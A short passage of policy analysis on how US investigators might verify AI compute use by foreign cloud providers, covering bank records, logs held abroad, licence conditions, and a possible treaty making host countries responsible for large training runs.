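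Bank records are even more sensitive, and investigators should usually ask for them only after something else has raised suspicion. A rule requiring payment records for every tenant would expose many honest companies' finances and produce more leads than BIS could follow.

Records held abroad are the hardest to get. BIS can make access to a neocloud's logs a condition of its next licence, but only if the neocloud wants more American chips. Payments in US dollars often pass through American banks, where US investigators can obtain the records. For payments in Malaysian ringgit or Chinese yuan, investigators would normally need help from the country where the bank is, and China would have little reason to help enforce US export controls against a Chinese company.

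A treaty could require governments to cooperate, although Scher and Thiergart stress that verification would take substantial political will. The treaty might also avoid some of the dispute over the last link by holding the host country responsible for every large training run on its territory. Malaysia could then use its own law to make neoclouds keep their logs and identify their tenants, but the parent's internal messages would still be in China.
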